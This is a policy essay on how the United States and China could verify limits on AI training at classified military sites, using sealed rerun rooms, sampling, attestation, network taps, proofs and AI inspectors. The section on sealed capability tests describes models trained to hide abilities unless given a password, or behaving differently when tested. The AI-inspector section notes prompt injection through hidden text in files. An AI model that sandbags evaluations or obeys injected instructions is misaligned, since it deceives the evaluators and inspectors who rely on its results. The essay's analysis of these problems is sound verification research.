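Suppose an American agency uses a model overnight to summarise intercepted phone calls, and Beijing picks a batch from 2:14 a.m. to check. The agency puts the calls, the model and the summaries into the sealed room. The computers there run the model on the calls again, get the same summaries and report a pass. Beijing learns that the batch came from a declared model, but not that it involved phone calls. If the batch had carried data for a secret training run, the agency could not have passed, because true records would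 have shown the training, false ones would not have matched the hash, and a refusal would have counted as a failure.

Neither state has to trust the other's computers, because the sealed room holds three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless their verdicts match. The host also gets a copy of every outgoing signal through an optical splitter made of fused glass strands, which has no electronics for either side to tamper with.

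*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes a simpler arrangement with one small cluster whose security both sides can confirm. But the two governments would have to agree on a single machine. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms control talks never produced a chip design that both Washington and Moscow trusted, though each was willing to trust its own chips. Three clusters are therefore probably easier to negotiate than one, though the two sides would have more equipment to guard.

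### How many samples are enough?

If a fraction f of the logged segments is false, n random checks find at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

The table applies this to a site with 950,000 chips, the number estimated earlier for Amazon's planned government expansion. It assumes that the log covers every chip for the whole period and that every check of a false segment detects it.

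| False share of the log | Time the hidden chips need for 10^26 operations | 30 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 102 days | 60% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 305 days | 26% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 8 years | 3% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

Three hundred checks would very probably expose any hidden run that could pass the threshold within a year. At a smaller site, the same run would take up a larger share of the log, so fewer checks would be enough.

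A ban on particular uses would need far more checks, because one forbidden request may take only a few seconds of computing. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks would detect false reporting with 96 percent confidence if 0.1 percent of the work were misreported. A single illegal order to a targeting system would be a much smaller share of the work. Sampling is therefore much better suited to limiting the scale of training than to limiting use.

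Honest hosts can also fail checks. If one check in 1,000 wrongly fails an honest segment, an honest host has a 95 percent chance of at least one false alarm over 3,000 checks, but only about a 10 percent chance over 100. A commenter on Cankaya's draft worried that a cheat could hide among such errors until the inspecting state learned to ignore them. Cankaya wants the two governments to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate a failed check, but doesn't specify the procedure. For a limit on scale, a second round of checks would probably settle most cases, because a violation of 3 percent would keep producing failures at about 30 times the rate of honest errors.

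### Can the computers repeat the work exactly?

The scheme depends on reruns giving the same result. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly and sometimes change a word in the answer. Cankaya proposes that the host record the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. With these details, another machine can reproduce the original order of the sums.

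One commenter said this demanded much more than the draft implied, because a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would prevent a match. Cankaya replied that exact repetition is already normal for inference under fixed conditions, citing DeepSeek's V4 model. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

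Checking a training run would require the host to save copies of the weights along the way, so that the computers in the sealed room could rerun a stretch between two copies. If a permitted run of 10^25 FLOP were divided into 10,000 stretches, the 200-billion-weight model used in earlier examples would need four petabytes of storage, at 400 gigabytes a copy, and more if the host also had to save the training software's other working data. Rerunning 300 stretches would take 3 percent of the original computing, or about 87 H100s for 100 days, which is affordable but requires more than a few machines. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of recognising code and data designed to defeat partial reruns.

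Cankaya would start by verifying inference and rely on tests of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Verifying inference also helps limit training, because the time chips spend on verified inference is unavailable for training. If inspectors can account for 97 percent of the chips' time at the 950,000-chip site, a training run using the remaining 3 percent would take over three months to reach 10^26 operations.

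The host also has to account for idle chips, which could be a problem for armed forces that keep spare capacity for a crisis. It could switch the chips off under seal, or it could leave no room for a model by filling their memory with random data from the inspecting state, then answer surprise questions about that data. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and their storage drives hours. Nobody appears to have shown that an inspector can use such questions to reliably distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

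### Signed statements from the chips

An AI chip could report on its own activity through attestation. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software, and the chip uses a secret internal key to sign a statement of what it has run. A related feature, Confidential Computing, keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so the inspecting state could test the host's model without either side seeing the other's material. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has already tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

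Chip-based evidence could show more about the work than any outside instrument, but it is only as reliable as the company that made the chip. Baker and colleagues give reasons to expect that skilled attackers can break current versions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the method as still needing research and says existing versions cannot cover jobs that run on several chips at once. It takes that limitation from an older report, which added that NVIDIA had suggested fixing it in its next generation, so newer chips may already handle such jobs better.

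Several groups want to add purpose-built security hardware to the chips instead of relying on what the manufacturer included. In one proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think some versions could work with existing equipment, but the strongest would need new hardware next to the chip. Cankaya doubts that two rivals will ever trust the same complex processor, because someone can alter a chip during manufacture in ways that even an electron microscope would probably miss.

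### Cables and power meters

Network taps, the devices that copy traffic in the scheme above, are more mature. The German stock exchange operator used 60 of them to capture and timestamp the traffic on its trading network. Making them safe for two enemies to share is the new part. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they still have to test the design on real equipment.

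Network equipment could also limit how much data flows between groups of chips, an idea that Cankaya and colleagues credit to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report. Chips that answer questions can work in separate groups of a few hundred, but chips that train one model together have to exchange updates constantly. For the 200-billion-weight model, each update is about 400 gigabytes. Over a link of one gigabit per second, one exchange would take nearly an hour, and 100,000 training steps would take ten years. The training methods mentioned earlier, which cut this traffic by a factor of 100, would shorten that to 37 days. The limit would therefore have to become stricter as training methods improved. It could be much stricter than one gigabit per second, since most answers are only text.

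Power readings are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* relied on simulated data, but real measurements are becoming available, including recordings from NVIDIA H200 chips running training during declared inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) lists these recordings among its sources. Two papers from autumn 2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examine what physical signals can identify and the limits of power measurements.

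A power meter would need to be very accurate to check a limit at a large site. If its readings left 5 percent of the computing at the 950,000-chip site unexplained, the host could reach 10^26 operations in about two months without exceeding the margin of error. Random reruns would be much better at catching this. If 5 percent of the reported work were false, 60 reruns would have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. Operators also have ordinary reasons to smooth out the power demand of training runs, which would make the readings harder to interpret. Cryptographers have recovered secret keys from very detailed power readings, so a military host would probably agree only to coarse ones.

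### Proofs that need no sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof, the cryptographic idea behind the warhead test described earlier, could let a host prove that a model produced a given answer without showing anyone the model or the question. The inspecting state would need no equipment near the secrets. It would still need the hashes, because a proof that one calculation was done as claimed does not cover calculations the host left out.

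These proofs are slow to produce. *TensorCommitments* (2026) puts the proving time for a large language model at minutes per query. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens. Running the model normally on that much text takes about a second.

Random sampling keeps the computing load manageable. In tests, the time per proof grew roughly with the square root of the model's size, so a proof for a 200-billion-weight model might take 53 minutes. Three hundred of these proofs would occupy 11 chips for a day. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the largest model tested, but even if it is ten times too low, a government could afford the chips.

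Other problems are harder to solve with money. The proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, so reproducing the chips' exact answers inside a proof remains an open problem. Most proof systems hide the weights but require the host to publish the model's design, which a military developer may consider equally secret. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* also cites an attack that uses weights requiring almost no real computation. A host might declare a heavy workload, prove it was done, and still have most of its chips free for other work.

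### AI inspectors

A computer can easily confirm that the host used an approved model, but deciding whether thousands of lines of code amount to a prohibited experiment is much harder and requires judgement. An AI inspector could read the secret material inside the sealed room and report only a verdict. The host could then erase the inspector, including its memory of the material. That would solve a problem Vaynman raised about human inspectors, who remember what they saw even if the host confiscates their notes.

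*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an early version of an AI inspector. A language model examines private files inside a protected part of a chip and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. The chip signs the result. The system can run entirely inside the protected area, which limits it to small open-weight models, or it can send the reasoning to a more capable commercial model elsewhere. A classified site would have to use the small models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tries a similar approach in three applications. Both depend on the protected hardware that Cankaya considers unsuitable for rivals, but the AI inspector could run on the three separate clusters instead.

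*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that AI systems of this kind could be feasible within one to four years. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, who used Claude to tell training from inference and to judge a model's size from readings such as power, memory use and temperature. This is much easier with data that nobody has altered to mislead than with files the host has written to deceive the inspector. Text hidden in a file can also give an AI inspector new instructions, a weakness that *Agentic Witnessing* acknowledges.

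The two governments would also have to choose a model. China is unlikely to accept Claude, and the United States is unlikely to accept a model from a PLA institute. Each could supply its own, but the verdicts might then differ even if neither side cheated. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points out known theoretical limits on how efficiently anyone can check a computation that consults an outside judge, even when nothing is secret. An agreement that limited only the scale of training could avoid most of these difficulties, because its inspectors could rely on reruns and arithmetic.

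### Where the main assessments differ

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering. Each could in principle check an agreement by itself, so a state that cheated would have to evade all of them. But the team expects the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. Only the methods that rely on people could start soon, and nobody knows how well they would work.

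Ben Harack and colleagues sound more confident in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), describing their approaches as "workable". They see investing in verification now as a way to make later agreements politically possible. The two reports differ mostly in emphasis, since according to both, progress will depend on research that governments have yet to fund adequately. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) likewise calls for confidential ways to check claims about frontier models.

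Researchers disagree more about how quickly states could begin. Cankaya wants a system that engineers can install in weeks or months from existing parts, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the computers it monitors and ideally less than 1 percent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as ready for use now, but not attestation for large training runs. Inspectors could therefore start counting racks and checking seals well before anyone finished the sealed room, though this would establish only how much training a site could do.

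Researchers also disagree about how much detail an inspecting state needs. Cankaya considers total training compute too coarse and wants evidence that identifies every run of a model. Baker and colleagues focus on work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Coarser evidence is adequate for checking a limit of 10^26 FLOP and is less likely to expose the inspected state's secrets. Finer evidence would also support rules on how models are used, but it would require an intelligence agency to keep records of everything it asked its models.

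MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is much less protective of secrets. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and both would receive the treaty body's declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. That would reassure a government that did not trust an international agency to interpret the evidence. But because the rival would see whatever the agency saw, anything sensitive would have to be removed in the sealed room before the agency received the results. How much a complete system would leak is still unknown, since the tests known to Daley covered only six narrow tasks.

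### What changes on a classified network

Attestation is much less convincing between rival states than in a commercial setting, because the chip manufacturer is practically on the host's side rather than a third party. Most American classified clusters use NVIDIA or Amazon chips, whose makers are subject to American law. Beijing would have to assume that Washington could compel them to sign a false statement. Washington would assume that Beijing could do the same with Huawei, which has also worked on confidential computing.

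Outside equipment would meet strong resistance. A Chinese-approved tap that sends data to Beijing would break IL6's ban on outside connections, even if the data are meaningless hashes. Cankaya's safeguards would let American technicians see every outgoing signal and re-send it at fixed times, so the timing could not carry a message. A tap could also combine a day's hashes into one, which an official could read out over the telephone. Sending a single hash would also hide how busy the site had been, so Beijing could not use the volume of hashes to predict a military operation.

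The sealed room is a greater risk than the taps because it holds the secrets themselves, including on a computer the rival trusts. Cankaya accepts a little leakage through the taps but warns that even a few bits from the sealed room could matter. For example, a rigged computer could send a one-bit signal by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the design limits the number of permitted faults. The room might need only three racks, so the host could guard it far more closely than a whole data center.

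The host must also keep all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires. German described classified systems that can delete every question and answer after use, but this scheme would forbid that. An agency would have to build an archive of everything its analysts had asked, an obvious target for spies. A random sample could come from any of the compartments that keep an agency's secrets apart, so the agency might need a separate sealed room for each of its most sensitive compartments.

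Some of the work, such as scientific simulation, may have nothing to do with AI. Inspectors can't take the host's word that a job was a simulation, since a cheating host would make the same claim. But the United States seems very unlikely to rerun a warhead simulation on a computer that China had approved. A host could move such work to machines outside the monitored cluster, as long as those machines were too few or too poorly connected to train a large model.

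Proving that the log is complete is harder still. A tap at the edge of a cluster records what enters and leaves, but not what the chips do inside it. Cankaya and colleagues say their device does not directly prevent hidden work and only makes it hard to get the results out. This is a serious obstacle to cheating at a commercial site, because a secret model is of little use until it reaches customers. On a classified network, the users may already be inside, so the results may not need to get out.

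The taps would therefore have to go around the chips, with the analysts on the outside, rather than around the whole network. Any answer from a secret model would then cross a tap, and a rerun with the declared model would fail to reproduce it. The secret weights might still leak out, hidden inside ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage, but only if the site could make its software fully repeatable. None of these checks would reveal chips that the host never declared, so outside intelligence would have to find them.

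*Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* argues that once a check has been shown to reveal no legitimate secret, refusing it amounts to a confession. The argument would be strong if the two governments agreed on whether this had been shown. A commenter replied that a sufficiently cautious organisation treats any outside access as a risk, and that supporters of a check must show the risk is small. Coe and Vaynman's work supports the commenter, since a compliant state can have good reasons to refuse access. Refusing to help test a method on a mock site with no secrets would be more suspicious.

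### Sealed tests of capability

The same room could also be used to test what a model can do. The host would load the model, the inspecting state would load encrypted questions, and the computers would output only whether the score was above an agreed limit. For example, the test could show that a government model was no better than a public one at writing cyberattacks, regardless of how much computing went into it.

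Both sides would have secrets to protect. If the host saw the questions, it could prepare the model for them, and it might learn which weaknesses the inspecting state knows how to exploit. Even a pass or fail result reveals some information about the model, and the inspecting state can learn more by repeating the test. Ten results at different thresholds can distinguish 1,024 levels of ability, enough to measure a rival's model quite precisely. The agreement would therefore have to fix the thresholds and the number of tests in advance.

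A low score can also be misleading. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contains a password. A host could do this deliberately, and a model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found the same year that a little further training on good examples often restores hidden abilities. A serious test would therefore let the inspecting state's software question the model and also train a copy of it inside the room. The host would be reluctant to allow that, and a skilled one might hide the ability so that it survived this training. A high score is much stronger evidence, because a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks.

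There is also no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm independently, and that AI has nothing comparable. A model's test score depends on the questions, the tools it may use and how long it may work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit to continuous checks that can withstand deception. A rival testing a military model would need the highest level, but even the best outside assessments of commercial models lack features standard in other industries.

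The host could also present one model for testing and use another. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine commercial AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that the model on offer was the one evaluators had tested. They would have even less evidence on a classified network. To allow a check, the sealed room could record a hash of the tested weights, and later reruns could confirm that sampled answers came from the same weights. The host would have to submit every updated version for testing. This would be a nuisance for a developer that adjusts its models every few weeks, and a military at war might refuse to wait.

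## Could classified work be exempted, capped or only declared?

A government that refuses to let a rival sample its classified computing might still accept a limit on training if its secret sites faced fewer requirements. Negotiators could exempt all military work, exempt a fixed number of chips, let classified sites run finished models but not train them, or cover every site and let the host hide what inspectors don't need to see. Exempting all military work would make a limit of 10^26 FLOP nearly worthless. Exempting about 1,000 chips would add little risk at first, because a state could probably hide that many anyway, but the exemption would become more dangerous every year as training methods improved. The United States and China have not publicly discussed any of these designs. In 2026 they agreed to talk about AI risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by an American official's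 account, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

### Four ways to treat classified sites

| Design | What the rival learns | What stays hidden | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | At most, which sites are exempt | Everything inside them | The state trains the forbidden model at an exempt site |
| Fixed allowance of unmonitored chips | The largest number of chips outside inspection | What they do, and perhaps where they are | Better methods make the same chips more powerful, and extra chips can pass as exempt ones |
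| Inference only, checked at the perimeter | The size and location of each site, and fingerprints of its traffic | Questions, answers and documents | The site produces training material for chips elsewhere |
| Full coverage under managed access | Chip counts, plus sampled evidence of what the chips did | The contents of the samples | The host refuses, or the inspectors learn how to attack the site |

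Full exemption is the easiest option to negotiate and the closest to existing practice. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both leave out military systems, and nuclear safeguards let a state withdraw submarine fuel from inspection. But an exemption could cover a large amount of computing. If Amazon's planned expansion for government customers held 950,000 chips, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in three days. A government could also widen the exemption by relabelling data centers as military. The planned data center at Fort Bliss is on Army land and the Army receives computing as rent, so it could plausibly call the whole site military. The limit would still restrain commercial developers, but the strongest models might then exist only on networks that no outsider can see. Under MAIM, rivals would want to sabotage that kind of project.

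A rule allowing only inference would permit most known classified work, which consists of searching, summarising and answering questions. To enforce this, inspectors would put recording devices on the cables around the chips and restrict how fast groups of chips exchange data. Cankaya and colleagues' recording device is not meant to cover undeclared chips, so this design also needs a reliable count of the chips elsewhere.

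The rule has a gap because inference can produce training material. Generating text takes about a quarter of the computing in reinforcement learning, and learning from it takes the rest. The larger military programme in the earlier estimates would generate 10 trillion tokens and use 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. An inference-only site could generate all those tokens without breaking the rule. If the developer then trained only on the best tenth of them, the learning would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 exempt chips at another site could perform in 35 days. Running the whole programme on those chips would take 15 months. The selected text would be about four terabytes. A limit on bulk transfers out of the site might catch it, but it would also fit on one portable drive.

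An inference-only rule would also forbid fine-tuning on secret documents, which the Pentagon was discussing in March 2026. The rule would probably need an allowance for such fine-tuning.

Full coverage would give the rival the most evidence but also require the most from the host. Inspectors would count every classified chip and sample the records of what each one ran, while the host would conceal or filter everything else. The sampling methods are unfinished, so for now the host would have good reason to refuse.

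### How many unmonitored chips could a state keep?

Suppose each state may keep a fixed number of NVIDIA H100 chips that no inspector monitors, and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Ten thousand chips would perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A thousand chips would take about eight years.

These times assume that training methods stay the same. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a run that starts y years after the agreement needs only

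10^26 ÷ 3^y

operations to produce a model as capable as 10^26 operations would have produced on the day of signing. The table gives the length of that run.

| Exempt H100s | Start at signing | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 2.6 years | 320 days | 107 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 96 days | 32 days | 11 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days | 1 day |

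A state with 1,000 chips would finish in eight years if it started at once, but in under three if it first spent two years waiting for better methods. A state with 10,000 chips has no reason to wait, because it would finish its first run before the methods had improved enough to make up for the delay.

Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A secret improvement of that size would shorten the 290 days to 40.

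To keep the time at a year, the allowance would have to start at about 7,900 chips and fall to 2,600 after one year, 880 after two and 290 after three. The threshold would have to fall at the same rate. Few armed forces would agree to give up two thirds of their private computing every year. Negotiators should define the allowance by computing speed rather than number of chips, since 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days.

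A thousand chips would still be useful to an intelligence agency. By the earlier estimates, in five weeks they could fine-tune a separate model for each of a hundred secret compartments, on 20 million pages each. They would be too few to run AI agents for a large military, so most classified inference would have to run on monitored chips.

An allowance of that size also means losing little evidence, because satellites can't reliably find a site with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. MIRI's researchers think investigators could probably find a cluster of 10,000, but are unsure about one of 1,000. Analysts might fail to trace about a million chips worldwide, a hundred times the larger allowance of 10,000.

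However, if a spy finds 800 chips in a tunnel, the accused state can say that they belong to its allowance. Inspectors could largely prevent this by having each state name the rooms that hold its exempt chips and by counting the chips on delivery, before they go inside. The rival would then know where the chips are but not what they are used for. The allowance would also have to cover the whole state. If ten agencies, or ten allies, each had their own 1,000 chips, they could combine them into the larger cluster.

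### From an allowance to a breakout time

Breakout time also depends on how much training the state can start with:

breakout time = (threshold − training already in the model) ÷ (chips × operations per second)

The breakout takes 290 days if a state with 10,000 exempt chips trains a model from scratch. If the state starts from a copy of a commercial model already trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, only 10^25 FLOP remain, and the breakout takes 29 days. The rival could easily miss it. Under MIRI's draft, for example, states update their chip registers only every 90 days, and the exempt chips would not be listed.

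The agreement could restore most of the lost time by capping permitted models at 10^25 FLOP and treating 10^26 as the point at which rivals may respond. A breakout from the largest permitted model would then take 260 days. Without that gap, negotiators would have to cut the allowance from 10,000 chips to about 1,100 to get the same warning time.

A state that breaks the agreement openly can expel the inspectors and use its monitored chips too. With 950,000 of them, it would pass the threshold in three days if it trained a model from scratch, or in about seven hours if it started from the near-limit commercial model. The outcome depends on how many chips the state has and whether anyone can stop them from working together, and the size of the allowance makes almost no difference. The MIRI draft mentions two remedies without adopting either. Each side could have switches that permanently disable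 the other's clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several states to keep running. Commanders are unlikely to accept either on a system that the armed forces need in wartime.

Treaties usually require a state to give notice before it withdraws. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for a cap on training compute. The scenario is that a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members need to be free to respond by then. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must first give up its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A shorter notice period protects the departing state but leaves the remaining members less protected. However, a government that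 already has the chips could ignore the notice requirement and finish a forbidden run long before either period ended.

### What published proposals say about military work

The MIRI draft contains no military exemption. It would ban training new models with more than 10^24 FLOP, or training existing models further with more than 10^23 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval for each run between 10^22 FLOP and those limits. At sites that matter to national security, the checks could be more automated and foreign inspectors could have less physical access. According to the commentary, armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and other members might consider special treatment unfair.

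Some ordinary classified work would need a rival's approval under these thresholds. Training a 200-billion-weight model once on 20 million secret pages takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly above the approval threshold. The agency would also have to give the treaty body's staff supervised access to the training data, in this case the secret reports. The draft would log that access and protect the data against copying, but the staff could still remember what they read. Reinforcement learning on military tasks, which would take at least 3 × 10^23 FLOP by the earlier estimate, would be illegal for any existing model. The draft provides special treatment for sensitive sites in chip monitoring, but not in its article on training. The treaty body could authorise exceptions for activities it considers safe, but the draft's examples include medical technology and self-driving vehicles, not intelligence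 analysis.

The draft leaves only clusters with the power of 16 H100s or fewer unmonitored. MIRI's researchers calculate that a 16-H100 cluster would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They use a chip speed about 2.5 times the one assumed here, at which 1,000 chips would take 12 days. A low threshold therefore leaves almost no room for a military allowance.

The draft also provides for inspections of suspicious sites, but an executive council would have to approve each one by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own bases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes against it.

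Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a different idea, tracking how much compute each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. The idea comes from *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by two researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, who put it more tentatively. They would monitor only military systems because a wider scheme might harm innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness. They suspect that compute indicates danger better in military AI than in AI generally, and they call for experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning to test this. They don't propose a threshold or an inspection procedure.

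Monitoring only military compute would be nearly the reverse of an exemption, because it would cover the sites that states most want to hide and leave out the commercial ones. A government could train a forbidden model in a commercial data center and then copy the weights to its classified network without further training, so this kind of monitoring could not enforce a limit on scale by itself. It might suit an agreement on specialised weapons models that armed forces train themselves, if the experiments support the researchers' suspicion.

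### Which disclosures reveal least?

States could also exchange information before they agree on any limit. MIRI's researchers suggest one possible path, in which the United States and China begin with limited declarations about chips and research. They would then move to confidential yearly reports on important AI systems and data centers, and to advance notice of large training runs. The list below gives the five kinds of disclosure that seem most relevant to classified work, ordered by judgement from least to most revealing.

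Incident notices reveal the least, because a state sends one only after something has gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. Company reports might not cover a model that only the military operates, so the armed forces would have to report incidents too.

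A military notice could still be sensitive. According to War on the Rocks (2026), an American website on defence and foreign policy, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. A prompt notice about such an error might prevent a war, but it could also show a rival where the military relies on AI and how to mislead it. Triolo expects that whether an incident channel survives will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Each notice would prove only that a state was willing to admit a failure. It would not reveal the scale of training, and a rival could conclude nothing from an absence of notices.

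A single national total for classified chips reveals more, since it shows roughly how much computing a state could use in a war. If the total were accurate, a rival could use it to work out the most training those chips could do and calculate a breakout time.

The rival could compare the total with sales and import records, but those have gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that financial regulators can rely on banks to report on their customers, whereas some owners run their own computers, with no intermediary to report on them. China would have another reason to understate its total, because an accurate one would include smuggled chips and help Washington enforce its export controls. An agreement might therefore have to forbid using the declarations for export enforcement.

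A list of sites would be easier to check than a national total, since satellites could photograph each one. It would also make any undeclared data center above the agreed size a violation in itself, but it would give a rival a list of targets.

Advance notice of large runs reveals a state's plans and, over time, the pace of its research. It proves little by itself, since a state could announce a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and let it continue to 10^26. It helps mainly by making an unannounced run a violation even below the limit, so that if a spy finds one, the state can't easily explain it. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches of their long-range missiles, and each could check the announcements by detecting the other's launches, but nobody can detect the start of a training run from outside.

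Of the details a government could declare about a classified model, the name of the public model it derives from may reveal the most. A rival could study the public model for weaknesses, such as images it misreads or text that misleads it, and try to exploit them in the classified one. If the rival knew how much training the public model had received, it would also learn the minimum total for the classified model, but checking a limit requires knowing the maximum.

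Inspectors might be able to test such a claim in a sealed room. Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University showed in 2025 that a statistical comparison of weights can reveal whether two language models have a common origin. The comparison would not show how much training came afterwards. An American claim would be harder to check than a Chinese one, because Beijing has no copy of the weights of Claude or ChatGPT to compare with a classified version. The developer would have to supply one, and Beijing would have to trust that it was genuine, just as a warhead inspector has to trust that the reference warhead is genuine.

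### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed only to the least revealing of these disclosures. In September 2026, before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to War on the Rocks, American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the summit, the two sides agreed on what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

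The American account of the summit also mentions a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account mentions continuing the dialogue, jointly preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it under human control. Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification or enforcement, so War on the Rocks treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. Its examples include the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which the United States used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Such measures can work without inspections, but states can easily abandon them. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

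In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which relies on the Indian newspaper The Hindu, gives a similar account. Shared test methods would help if the two governments wanted to limit capability, because they would need to accept the same tests. But a classified model may never have a public release, so practices built around public release could miss it.

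Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This seems to leave room for autonomy in minor actions, although his first statement covers every military decision. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Rediff quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as saying only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

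Even if both governments understand this agreement in the same way, it limits only how they use AI, not how they train it. A state could secretly train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and still comply, as long as an officer approved the model's recommendations. A rival could hardly check even that, because it can't see whether the officer considered a recommendation or just clicked to accept it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

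China's own proposals also focus on principles. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China asks states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage, and warns of "strategic miscalculation". The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls for prudence in military research. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, which presumably include American export controls on chips. Neither document proposes a cap on training compute or inspections of military sites. Beijing would probably want easier access to chips in return for accepting a limit, but Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

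The two governments may not go much further soon. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA.

### The case against any limit

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said "we have to be careful". A cap on training would clearly be the kind of control he opposes, but incident notices and chip totals would not, since a government can report how many chips it has without giving any up.

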